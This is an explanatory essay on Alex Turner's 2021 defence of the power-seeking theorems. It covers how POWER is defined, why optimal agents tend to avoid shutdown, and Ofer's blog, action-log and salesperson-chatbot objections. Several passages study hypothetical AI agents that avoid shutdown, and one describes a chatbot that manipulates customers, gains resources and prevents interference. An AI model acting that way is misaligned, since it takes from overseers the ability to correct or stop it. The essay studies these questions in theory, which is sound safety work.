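# Are the Markov decision process models in the power-seeking theorems arbitrary? Alex Turner's 2021 defense

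## The power-seeking theorems and the charge that their models are arbitrary

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose actions step by step to earn reward. Alex Turner developed them with several co-authors while he was a graduate student at Oregon State University. They bear on an old worry about artificial intelligence, that staying switched on and gathering resources might be useful to machines with very different goals. Roughly, in environments with the right structure, the best plan for most goals keeps the agent's options open.

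Critics objected that the "structure" of an environment depends on how the modeler describes it. In a short forum post in May 2021, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner argued that the modeler can't choose that description freely.

The worry is called instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals tend to want the same means. The usual examples are survival, energy and computing power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad counts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version as a leading statement of the thesis. Bostrom held that some instrumental values would help an agent reach its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that a broad spectrum of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

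The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubted in 2019 that artificial intelligence would seek power, arguing that it never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replied that the tendency comes from the structure of the agent's environment, not from instinct. The charge that the models are arbitrary matters so much because if that structure only reflects the modeller's choices, this reply to the sceptics is much weaker.

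### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and his co-authors work with Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and not on how the agent got there. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Add a reward function, which attaches a number to each state, and the agent has something to aim for. Leave it out and what remains is a rewardless MDP. This is what Turner means by an "MDP model". (He does not mean the agent's own picture of the world.)

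Pac-Man is the running example. The states are configurations of the game, the actions are moves, and the transition function covers walls, ghosts and so on. When a ghost catches the player for the last time, the game enters a terminal "game over" state, which it can never leave. Turner and colleagues keep all of this but drop the score, and ask what a good player would do under other reward functions. These include very strange ones, such as a function that gives a point for every moment spent in the top left corner, or one that gives points only for one particular game-over screen.

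How good a plan is also depends on the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts. At γ = 1/2, reward one step away counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. When γ is near 1, the reward where the agent ends up matters far more than the reward it collects on the way. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible under the given reward function.

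### Measuring power

In ordinary speech, power is something like the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they turn out to be. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number, which they write in capitals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state s onwards under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The expectation averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution 𝒟. The fraction in front rescales the sum over an endless future, which would otherwise grow without bound as γ approaches 1, into something like reward per step.

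The simplest choice of 𝒟 is IID (independent and identically distributed) rewards, where each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, the agent collects R(s) at every step forever, so V* is R(s)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by the fraction (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(s). Under the uniform distribution, R(s) averages 1/2, so a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

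Suppose the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there. It will pick the state with the higher reward, and the higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3. With three such options, the average is 3/4. POWER therefore increases with the number of options, as one would hope from the definition.

An action "seeks POWER" compared with another when it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. An optimal agent need not do this. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3, for an agent that cares fully about the future. Going north keeps three final destinations within reach, but going north-east reaches two of them sooner. Under uniform IID rewards, north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. The theorems therefore need conditions under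 which power-seeking is optimal for most goals, and a definition of "most".

### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues instead count the permutations of any given one. Each permutation shuffles which states get which rewards.

Turner's post opens with a diagram in which an agent in state 1 can go down to state 3, which is terminal, or right to state 2. From state 2 it can reach three other terminal states, one directly and two through another junction. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four terminal states in 24 ways. The largest reward is at state 3 in six of these and at one of the states reached through state 2 in the other 18. An agent that cares only about where it ends up therefore goes right in 18 of the 24 cases, whatever the four rewards are.

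The proofs swap rewards between states. If a reward function makes down the best choice, exchanging the reward of state 3 with that of a terminal state on the right makes right the best choice. Each reward function that favours down therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour down. Turner gave an example on the podcast AXRP in September 2021. If an objective highly rewards being eaten by the first ghost, swapping that reward with the reward for dying on level 53 produces an objective that favours staying alive for quite a while.

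Formally, an inequality holds "for most" reward functions when, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly satisfy the inequality as violate it. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions.

"Most" is weaker here than in everyday use, because a bare majority or even a tie is enough, although the theorems also give conditions under which not every case can be a tie. More importantly, the count gives every permutation the same weight, while the people who design an agent do not choose its goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are likelier to specify some permutations than others. When rewards are IID, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so there is no need to count permutations, and the claim is simply about which option is more likely to be optimal.

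### The theorems

One of the results, Proposition 6.9, holds at every discount rate. If the agent's options after one action include an exact copy of its options after another, then, under some conditions on how the two sets of futures connect, the action that leaves more options tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone on a shopping trip who can phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say "I hate you". Everything still possible after the insult is also possible after the polite call, and so is a lift. Real environments seldom contain an exact copy of one set of futures inside another, which limits where the result applies.

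Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, for which only long-run behaviour matters, such as staying in one state forever or cycling through several. Turner and colleagues call these long-run patterns recurrent state distributions. Suppose one set of them contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that the patterns in these two sets share no states with any outside pattern that could be best for some reward function. Then, for most reward functions, a policy that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller.

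Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, then most reward functions make ending up outside the chosen state at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. If there is a third, it is false that most reward functions make ending up in the chosen state at least as likely to be optimal. The corollary covers where agents settle, not which states they pass through, so a robot may still cross the middle of a room without staying there. But an agent that enters a terminal state can't leave it, so avoiding settling there means avoiding it entirely. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that such agents tend to avoid being shut down, and that a Pac-Man player with no score to chase still tends to avoid the nearest ghost.

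The theorems cover agents with optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Theorem 6.13 and its corollary cover only average reward. POWER changes smoothly as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so a strict ranking of actions by POWER carries over to discount rates near 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work whether the results about which actions are probably *optimal* carry over too. Turner's claim in the post that most reward functions avoid the ghost "when the discount rate is near 1" therefore goes a little beyond what the final paper proves.

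The result for Pac-Man depends on which states the model lists, as Turner's AXRP interview showed. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether the game's last screen shows anything besides the words "game over". In the paper's version it shows the final configuration of the board, so a game can be lost in a great many ways. Filan pointed out that if every game ended on the same screen, the argument from variety would fail. Turner agreed. He said that agents that maximise average reward would then not need to have any particular preference for staying alive, and that one would have to look at agents that discount the future slightly to get the result back. The two versions of the game have the same ghosts, walls and rules for dying, and differ only in what the last screen displays.

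### The blog that no one reads

The dispute began in the comments on a draft report that Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made public in April 2021. The draft, later issued as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), referred readers to Turner's paper for a formal definition of power. A commenter called Ofer doubted that the formal concept matched the intuitive one.

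Ofer started from an example by Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors. A student leaving school can go straight to college or take a gap year first. Nearly all careers require college, and the gap year keeps every career open, so a patient student has more POWER after choosing the gap year. Yet for almost any career, the best plan is to enrol at once. Ofer added that a person does not seem to become less powerful, in the ordinary sense, just by paying the tuition. Turner replied that which choice gives more POWER depends on the student's time preferences, because college gives an impatient student quicker access to more careers, and so more POWER.

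Ofer then argued that, without a well-chosen reward distribution, POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the design of the state graph. This charge prompted the post. Suppose the student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and we count the blog's contents as part of the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every fork. With IID rewards, all the states the student could reach by a given time have equal POWER, even though nothing in the student's life has changed except the blog.

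Turner restates the objection in the post with the diagram of states 1, 2 and 3. He asks why we shouldn't treat state 3 as a million states that happen to look alike to us. There would then be a million places to end up below and still only three to the right, so under IID rewards a patient agent would go right about three times in a million instead of three times in four. The theorem would still be valid, but it would lead to the opposite conclusion.

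On the Carlsmith thread, Turner called the blog a "really weird" modelling choice and denied that such cases disqualify POWER as a formal version of power. But he accepted that there is some dependence on modelling choices, which one should weigh along with everything else, and he advised checking that conclusions hold under any plausible model, not just a favourite one. Ofer still objected that if a state records the position of every atom, different actions will lead to different states even without a contrived addition like the blog.

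Ofer and Turner disagreed partly because they were discussing different versions of the paper. The public version assumed IID rewards, and Ofer objected to that assumption. Turner was defending an unpublished revision that replaced it with the count of permutations described above. He said on the thread that the results no longer needed IID rewards, offered Ofer access to the draft, and later apologised under his own post for not making the difference clearer. The revised paper went online during that discussion, and Turner followed it with a post on the broadened theorems on 22 June 2021.

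The defence itself is slightly older. A comment on the Carlsmith thread, dated 26 May 2021, already links to it, so Turner must have published it by then. Its first sentence refers not to the paper but to "Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs", his forum article presenting the paper's results to a wider audience. (The article now bears the title *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and since May 2023 a note by Turner at the top has called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", for reasons that concern how training works and not how one counts states.)

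In the post, Turner says several people had told him that his results require subjective modelling decisions. He used to agree, but had come to believe this was a mistake. The theorems do give different answers for different models, but he argues that the agent's inputs and outputs, together with how its environment behaves, determine which model is right.

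## How the agent's inputs, outputs and environment fix the model

Turner's argument starts with the trained policy, which is physically a function that runs on a computer. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he says that this function takes in an encoded observation, such as a camera image or a Pac-Man screen, and outputs a probability for each encoded action. An action might be a number from 1 to 10 that goes to a motor or to the computer running the game. The observation and action encodings make up the interface between the agent and its environment. Whoever builds the agent chooses them, and anyone with access to the design can check them.

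Turner then adds the condition that the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and its latest action. Under this condition, the observations are the states of an MDP, the agent's encoded outputs are the actions, and the game's actual behaviour determines the transition function. The modeller could get a different model only by changing the agent's inputs, its outputs or the game.

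Turner therefore treats a rival description of the ghost as a factual claim. Suppose someone says that the "game over" state after the red ghost catches Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex different terminal states. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) If the agent's input is the game screen, this means that the ghost can leave the agent looking at any of 5 googolplex different screens. Turner calls this claim "both falsifiable and false". The game can't show that many different screens, because telling them apart would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits per observation, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

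Turner accepts that if this were true, one could write reward functions that valued each of those screens differently, and optimal policies really would tend to run into the ghost at once. The theorems would correctly describe that agent, but it would be a very strange one.

### Splitting a state into a million

Turner gives no figures for how much splitting a state matters, so the following calculation for his graph is not his own. This assumes IID rewards from a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero, and a discount rate so close to 1 that only the final state counts. With one terminal state below and three to the right, down is optimal with probability 1/4.

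If N copies replace the state below and the agent can choose which one to enter, it has N + 3 places to end up, and going down is optimal with probability N/(N + 3). For a million copies, that is about 0.999997. The agent doesn't need exotic abilities to choose among that many, since twenty left-or-right choices in a row can lead to 1,048,576 different endings.

If the copies must instead all share one reward, perhaps because the reward depends only on the words "game over", the best copy is worth the same as the single state was, and the probability is still 1/4.

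Or chance might pick the copy. The agent goes down and lands in one of the N copies at random, so going down is worth the average of N separate draws. Call that average M. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, down is optimal if all three rewards on the right fall below M, which happens with probability M³. Averaging over the possible values of M gives

$$\Pr(\text{down is optimal})=\mathbb{E}[M^{3}]=\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{8N}$$

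For N = 1 this is the original 1/4, and for a million copies it is barely above 1/8. This kind of split makes the ghost *less* attractive, which is the reverse of what the objection predicted, because the averaging removes the chance that the state below turns out to have a very high reward. (The 1/8 is specific to the uniform distribution. With exponentially distributed rewards, the probability would stay close to 1/4.)

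So calling one state a million states has no effect by itself. It makes the ghost attractive only if the encoding separates the copies, the agent can steer among them and the reward can differ between them. These conditions depend on the agent, the game or the goal, not on who draws the graph. Turner made a related point to Ofer in the comments, saying that the encodings determine which reward functions anyone can express and that it makes sense for the theory to reflect that.

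### Who chooses the interface

A commenter whom Turner calls Adam accepted the post's conclusion but not its reasoning. Adam agreed that the real world largely constrains the MDP once someone has chosen the interface, but objected that this choice is itself subjective. As an example, Adam imagined a version of Pac-Man with only three states: the starting state, the red ghost and "live-happily-ever-after". Moving towards the ghost leads to one ending and moving away leads to the other. With IID rewards, each ending is better half the time, so the theorems no longer imply a tendency to avoid the ghost.

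Adam thought that practical usefulness rules out the extremes. A model with very few states is easy to read and use, but an agent that relies on it will play badly. A model with more states captures subtler cases but is harder to work with. The three-state Pac-Man is therefore too simple for good play, and Ofer's blog is too complicated to be practical. Adam doubted that one true encoding balances simplicity and good play perfectly, but guessed that models near an acceptable balance would mostly agree about power-seeking.

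Turner replied that no balance needs striking, because the agent's architecture determines the interface, and what architecture we use is an empirical question. Adam answered that choosing the architecture *is* the subjective decision, and asked whether Turner really thought that an informal problem had only one possible encoding. Turner said that the encoding "doesn't have to be unique". To predict whether the agents we build will seek power, he proposed four steps:

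1. Take the underlying environment, which he assumes to be Markovian.
2. Consider the different state and action encodings that we might give the agent.
3. For each of these, fix a distribution over the reward functions that we expect to assign to the agent.
4. See what the theorems predict.

Anyone who says that "the MDP has a different model" must therefore either disagree about the environment or claim that the agent will physically receive a different encoding. The three-state Pac-Man model can be read either way. If it describes the ordinary game, it gets the dynamics wrong, because a player who escapes the ghost once can still be caught later. If it describes an agent that receives only three different inputs, it is about a different agent, and it would also fail Turner's condition, because whether that agent sees "alive" or "caught" next would depend on the parts of the maze that its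 input leaves out.

Turner makes a good case that an analyst who studies a particular agent can't freely choose the agent's model. In the exchange, this claim gets mixed up with another, that a task such as playing Pac-Man has only one possible model. Turner doesn't claim this, and it would be false, because two engineers can build two players with different inputs. Adam had already agreed that an architecture, once chosen, fixes the states and actions. Much of the remaining disagreement was over whether to call an engineer's decision "subjective".

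When nobody has built the agent yet, the prediction depends on beliefs about what it will be like. Turner said that his prediction has no subjective degrees of freedom given the dynamics, our beliefs about the architecture and our beliefs about the rewards that go with each architecture. But two careful forecasters may hold different beliefs about the architecture and rewards. They can argue about evidence, which is better than arguing about taste, yet they may still get different answers from the theorems.

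They would get roughly the same answers if the choice of encoding in step 2 rarely affected the prediction in step 4 much. Turner called this plausible but said he was not yet claiming it. He was right to hold back, because an agent that maximises average reward no longer has a particular reason to stay alive once every lost game of Pac-Man ends on the same screen.

Adam also worried about how to test a claim like the one about the 5 googolplex states. If we have to see what optimal policies do before we know which model is right, the theory can't help us avoid dangerous agents, because we would have to run them to find out. Turner answered that we don't have to run them, because the encodings and the dynamics already determine the model. He did find it interesting that if we knew the dynamics and saw how agents tended to behave, we would have some evidence about their encodings. For Pac-Man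 he is plainly right, because the code of the game and of the player contains everything we need. Nobody has the transition function for a robot in a busy street, so we would have to guess at the dynamics to predict what it would do. Those guesses can improve with observation, though, and not knowing the dynamics is no reason to assume a million hidden states.

Another exchange under the post concerned state abstraction, which means grouping states that don't need to be told apart. The other commenter has deleted their side of it. Judging by what Turner quoted, they doubted that one abstraction could suit every task, and suspected that the theory would be fragile when the reward reaches the agent separately from its sensors. Turner replied that giving the agent sensors and actions already completes the rewardless MDP, so there is no abstraction left to choose. He said he had been thinking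 about how people express rewards in practice, but the post did not cover that. The two never settled what they were disagreeing about, and Turner offered to continue on a call.

### When the interface fails or changes

The argument assumes that the agent's interface keeps working and stays the same. Turner mentions that the computer running Pac-Man might break down or be hit by a gamma ray, but considers this not worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. That seems fair for Pac-Man, but the best-known application of the theorems is to agents that avoid being shut down, and shutting an agent down may mean stopping the computer it runs on. The theorems treat shutdown as a terminal state, but a policy whose computer has stopped receives no observations, so we can't use its state encoding to determine whether "off" is one state or many.

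Ofer raised this problem in the comments, asking what the transition function looks like when the computer that runs the agent is down. Turner agreed that this complicates things, but said he was pretty confident that POWER would adapt to "appropriate ways of modelling the situation". He may be right, but someone would still have to decide which ways are appropriate, and the post was meant to remove that kind of choice.

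The condition that the agent sees everything relevant can fail in ordinary ways. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* deals with tasks that stop after a fixed time. If the agent can't see the clock, the same screen and action can lead to another screen early in the game but end the game later, so the observations are not Markovian. The remedy is to include the remaining time in the agent's input. This fits Turner's approach because it changes the agent and not just the analyst's description. But it also multiplies the states, since the same screen counts as a different state at each reading of the clock.

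Turner adds that he thinks his point also holds for partially observable environments. In one sense it does, because the encodings and the dynamics still fix what the agent is likely to see after any sequence of actions. But Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for fully observable MDPs, so the problem must first be converted into an MDP, and there is more than one way to do that. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that we can always treat the agent's whole history of observations and actions as the state. This gives us the tree from Ofer's example without any blog. Another textbook method treats the agent's beliefs about what it can't see as the state, which merges histories that leave it with the same beliefs. The two methods can give very different numbers of states for the same agent, and Turner doesn't say in the post which to use.

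The environment may also alter the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems this raises, contrasts the traditional picture of an agent that acts on its environment from outside with a physical agent made of parts that can be modified. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, lists the assumptions that must hold for reinforcement learning to apply fully, including that nothing can destroy the agent or add, remove or modify its sensors and actuators. Miles thinks these assumptions often fail, and gives the example of a household robot that gains and loses hardware.

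An ordinary model with hidden states can imitate such changes. When the robot picks up a camera, the model moves it to another layer of states, where everything works as before except that its observations are richer. Miles finds this unsatisfying because the agent jumps to a completely separate set of states although the world has hardly changed. He proposes a model in which sensors, actuators and the agent's "brain" all belong to the environment. This makes Turner's argument harder to apply, because engineers no longer set the interface permanently. The agent's actions partly determine what it can see and do later, so the analyst also has to know which interfaces it might acquire. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, likewise suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment.

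The dynamics also change if other agents learn, for example if the ghosts in Pac-Man learn from experience. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed during an episode, averaging over their possible actions gives an exact MDP for the remaining agent. If they update their policies between episodes, the next MDP has different transition probabilities, even though the rules of the game are the same. Each MDP is therefore correct only for a particular episode, but the states and actions stay the same, so the ghosts' learning doesn't justify modeling one ghost as a million states.

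### Where the agent ends

Jiang's example shows that the boundary between an agent and its environment need not be obvious. When agents play Atari games, a program usually shrinks each screen image before it reaches the neural network. The states are the small images if we count this program as part of the environment, and the full screens if we count it as part of the agent. In the second case, two screens that shrink to the same image are separate states. We could even take the emulator's entire memory, including its random number generator, as the state, which would make a game of chance deterministic.

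These alternatives are harder to dismiss than 5 googolplex ghosts, because the small image, the full screen and the memory all physically exist. Jiang finds that many learning algorithms behave the same wherever we draw the boundary between agent and environment, and that any fixed policy earns the same expected return from the start of the game. But the optimal values and the optimal policy can change, which is a problem for Turner because his theorems are about optimal policies.

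Turner's post suggests an answer by describing the state as what the policy function takes in when we train it, which for the Atari player is the small image. Everyone can apply this rule in the same way, but it leads to some odd results. If engineers froze the first layers of the network and trained only the rest, the boundary would presumably move inside the network, and the states would be patterns of activity that no human would recognise as a description of the game.

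Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further than Jiang in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on a choice of reference frame, which includes a choice of boundary, and they call such choices arbitrary. In one of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, and we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.

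Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work. They also admit that the boundary may be a special case, because drawing it involves selecting which system we mean and what its inputs and outputs are. They consider it natural, then, that a different boundary gives a different agent. Turner could accept this. The person and the person with the stick would be two agents, each with its own model, and the analyst could choose which one to study but not what its model looks like. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the compatible view that each agent has its own way of dividing up the environment.

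For agents built on language models, two descriptions of the same environment can differ enormously. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generates environments for agents that use software tools, for example to read email. To the people who implement such an environment, its state is just the contents of a few mock databases. To the agent, the state space is effectively infinite, because it includes text of any length, the outputs of tools and the history of the interaction. The developers therefore define the task, the tools and the scoring instead of a state space. Turner's rule defines the state as whatever the policy receives, which fits the agent's description better. But that input includes a record of the agent's own earlier actions, much like the blog that no one reads.

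## The action-log objection

Turner can reject Ofer's blog example if the blog's text never reaches the agent. But in the discussion under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Ofer extended the example to any MDP in which the agent always has the same number of actions. Ofer's method adds a log of all the agent's past actions to the state. The log affects nothing else, so Ofer calls the new model "functionally equivalent" to the old one. With IID rewards, though, no action in the new model leads to more POWER than any other. Ofer thought it made no sense that adding such a log could remove an agent's reasons for seeking power.

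### How the log makes a tree

A robot on a grid can go up and then left, or left and then up, and reach the same square. Both routes end in the same state without the log but in different states with it, because the logged actions differ. The graph therefore unrolls into a tree, as it did with the blog. With two actions available at every step, there are 2ⁿ possible states after n steps.

Suppose also that nothing in the environment is random. The part of the tree behind one action then has exactly the same shape as the part behind any other, and IID rewards treat them alike. Each action is therefore equally likely to be optimal, whatever the discount rate, and the states that the actions lead to have equal POWER. (A lottery behind only one of the actions would upset this, as it did when chance picked among the million copies.)

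Ofer said that *all* the states in the tree have equal POWER, which is slightly too strong. The theorems concern finite models, so the tree must end, and a state near the end has fewer outcomes ahead of it than one near the start. With uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1, a state with four end states ahead has a POWER of 4/5, a state with two has 2/3, and an end state has 1/2. But a choice between actions compares states at the same depth, which have equal POWER.

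If we count permutations instead of assuming IID rewards, the theorems of Turner and colleagues still give only a tie, because each action's futures contain a copy of the other's. Turner likewise told Ofer that equal proportions of all possible reward distributions favour each action.

### A shutdown example

The following numerical example is not from Ofer or Turner, who gave none. At each of two steps, an agent presses one of two buttons. The first press either shuts the agent down or leaves it on. If it is still on, the second press chooses between outcomes A and B. Rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the final state counts.

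Without a log, the three end states are off, A and B. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/3. POWER is 1/2 in the off state and 2/3 in the state where the agent is still on.

If a log keeps recording after shutdown, "off, then left" and "off, then right" become different states with separate rewards, even though the second press has no effect on the world after shutdown. There are now four end states, two on each side, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/2. POWER is 2/3 on both sides. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, although the off switch works as before.

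If we keep the log but use only reward functions that ignore it, both off states always have the same reward, so shutdown is again optimal with probability 1/3.

| Model and rewards | Chance that shutdown is optimal | POWER after shutdown | POWER if still on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log, IID rewards | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Log, IID rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Log, rewards that ignore it | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

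If a share p of the agent's possible goals treat every logged state separately and the rest ignore the log, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/3 + p/6. When p is 1/10, the probability is 0.35.

The gap grows when the agent can reach more outcomes. Suppose the second press can be any of 99 buttons, each leading to a different outcome if the agent is on. Then only 1% of goals that ignore the log favour shutdown, while half of the goals that depend on it still do. If p is 1/10, about 6% of all goals favour shutdown, and 5 of those 6 percentage points come from goals that depend on the log.

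### Turner's reply

Turner accepted that one can add a log to any MDP, and that "most" goals in the enlarged model then favour no particular action, but he did not think this was a fault in the theory. Suppose IID rewards in the original model make agents tend to avoid shutdown. The same reward functions, carried over to the model with the log, make agents avoid shutdown with the same probabilities. But these functions are unusual in the new model because they depend on the state of the world and never on the log. A distribution that was IID over the old states is therefore highly structured over the new ones.

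Spreading rewards evenly over the new states brings in a huge number of goals that could not be expressed before. For any sequence of actions, a reward function that gives 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise makes the sequence optimal. Turner quoted his co-author Rohin Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some goal of this kind, even a robot's constant twitching.

Turner thought it much harder to find such goals when rewards depend only on the state of the world. Other than valuing being dead above everything else, he struggled to name goals that would lead an agent to accept its own death. He challenged Ofer to write a reward function over Pac-Man states that would make a patient, optimal player begin by circling the level counterclockwise. He said such functions provably exist but seem harder to specify.

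Ofer replied that a constant reward function makes an agent indifferent to everything, and that anyone can write one with or without a log. This fairly answers the point about how easily we can write down a goal, but it doesn't affect the count in the shutdown example. That count changes because two off states can now have different rewards, however hard or easy those rewards are to describe.

Turner still expected the agents we build to show instrumental convergence, because the goals people might give them have a lot of structure.

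### The camera and the box

Ofer asked why the log deserved special treatment, since it is only a tiny part of the state. An ordinary room with a security camera can also contain a log. If the recorded video counts as part of the state, it works as a log because it shows everything a robot in the room does.

Turner answered that the camera stops working as an action log when something destroys the robot. After that, the video is the same whatever the robot would have chosen, and the usual argument for avoiding death applies. Ofer's log, by contrast, keeps recording the choices of an agent that has been "literally blown up". In the shutdown example, a camera would leave only one off state, so the probability would be 1/3.

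Ofer then replaced the robot's death with confinement in a box, where it can't affect anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, the robot is effectively dead, but the record of its movements can continue. Turner replied that the objection depends on structure, not size. In the unrolled model, the state splits neatly into a history of actions and a state of the world, which isn't true of most other objects in an environment. He later added that he found the camera example interesting but had decided to spend no more time on the thread. He never addressed the box in detail.

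Turner was right about size, at least for IID rewards, which give two states independent rewards whether the states differ in one recorded button press or in the fate of a city. Ofer held that a tiny log shouldn't change what most goals favour, and that seems correct for goals that anyone would plausibly give a machine. But it is false for IID rewards over the enlarged set of states, which is a good reason not to use them there.

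Turner was less convincing when he called the log supernatural. A policy may run on a server and send commands to a robot elsewhere. If a truck crushes the robot, the server can keep sending and recording commands, and an engineer may well have made that record part of the policy's input.

### The salesperson chatbot

Ofer's other main example was a sales chatbot, with one conversation per episode. The state might be all the text the customer and the chatbot have written so far. If this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window, nothing can stop the text from accumulating, and IID POWER favours no message over another.

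Turner agreed but saw no problem, because he could find no instrumentally convergent goals in that setting. Ofer thought a capable enough chatbot would have some, since it might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and prevent interference. Turner's reply, which does depend on the interface, was that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy and that Ofer had switched models. If the state contains only text, the wider world isn't part of the model. If the chatbot's messages can get it shut down, some branches end early and the tree is no longer regular.

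Ofer had in mind a model of the whole world. To avoid questions about the computer that runs the agent, Ofer proposed that the chatbot's text simply appears somewhere in an Earth-like environment, as if by magic. The state is a list of the positions of all the atoms, the transition function imitates physics, and the reward is the money that the customer pays. (Ofer admitted that the earlier description of the state as text had caused some of the confusion.)

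Turner granted this for the sake of argument. He said that if the world's state depends uniquely on the text the agent has produced, the model has the same structure as one with no world, in which the agent writes a string in slot 1, then another in slot 2, and so on. What optimal policies tend to do depends only on the model's structure. So if most goals led to a takeover in the Earth-like model, they would also favour certain strings in the model with only slots. Turner considered that absurd and called his reasoning "a knock-down argument".

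The objection shows that the graph alone can't produce the tendency. But translating one model into the other also changes how the goals are expressed. "Make the customer pay as much as possible" becomes a very complicated preference about strings, which nobody would write down if there were only strings. The two models therefore have the same graph but different plausible goals, and Ofer's case depended on the goals.

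Turner also asked what an agent could fear if nothing could stop its text from appearing. Ofer answered that people might notice what was happening and undo it. The text would continue but no longer achieve anything. An agent that cares about money would then lose something important, even though it would have as many branches ahead of it as before. IID POWER doesn't reflect the loss because it treats every difference between states as equally likely to matter.

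### Physics as a log

Ofer's argument applies whenever the complete present state is enough to work out everything the agent has done, even without a separate list of actions. Ofer pointed out that this is true of any deterministic, time-reversible environment, where the present state determines the one before it. We could run such a world backwards and see which action the agent took at each step, unless two actions would have had exactly the same effect. For example, if the student burns the blog's only printout, the smoke and heat still carry its text, spread over countless molecules.

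The condition is stronger than it may sound. We can undo any turn of a Rubik's cube, but many sequences of turns lead to the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which turns were made. A finite world also can't keep a complete log forever, because a state that holds N bits can record at most N choices between two actions. Ofer called the condition plausible for sufficiently complex environments like the real world, but did not prove that they meet it.

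Turner's argument handles this case quite well, because no agent receives every atom's position as input. A household robot's camera images don't show which of two routes it took last Tuesday, even if the dust on the floor does. Turner mostly argued about rewards rather than inputs.

### Which goals count

Ofer and Turner agreed on how POWER behaves in a tree, and that optimal behaviour does not always preserve the most POWER. Ofer drew a state where the agent can wait forever, with four other states below it where it can settle. Waiting preserves the most POWER because it keeps every option open, but with IID rewards there is a 4/5 probability that a patient agent will prefer to move on. Turner said that his theorem on long-run behaviour correctly predicts this, and admitted that the claim about control over the future was poorly worded in the older version of the paper.

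Turner and Ofer disagreed about whether instrumental convergence exists in a model with a log. For Turner, it exists if most goals over that model's states favour the same kinds of action, so adding the log removes it. Ofer preferred Bostrom's informal thesis about a wide range of goals, and wanted to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them. On that reading, a log that affects nothing can hardly determine whether instrumental convergence exists. Ofer's meaning is closer to the original worry, because recording what a machine does doesn't make us any safer.

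Ofer suggested weighting goals with a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Turner didn't object to using one in the formula for POWER, but he wasn't sure it would bring back the tendency to avoid shutdown, because many rewards that depend on the log are simple to write. Ofer answered that these are very few compared with all the rewards that depend on the log. Twenty presses of two buttons can produce over a million different logs, and a typical goal that values each log separately needs an entry for every one.

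A simplicity prior removes most of the complicated goals but does not resolve Turner's concern. A goal that rewards one particular sequence of 20 presses takes only 20 bits to specify, plus some fixed wording. Each such goal whose sequence begins with shutdown has an equally simple counterpart whose sequence begins with staying on, so together these goals favour neither option. The answer then depends on the share p of simple goals that depend on the log, which neither of them estimated. It also depends on the language used to describe the goals, because a language with a short word for the log gives more weight to goals about it. The prior therefore brings back some of the modeller's freedom.

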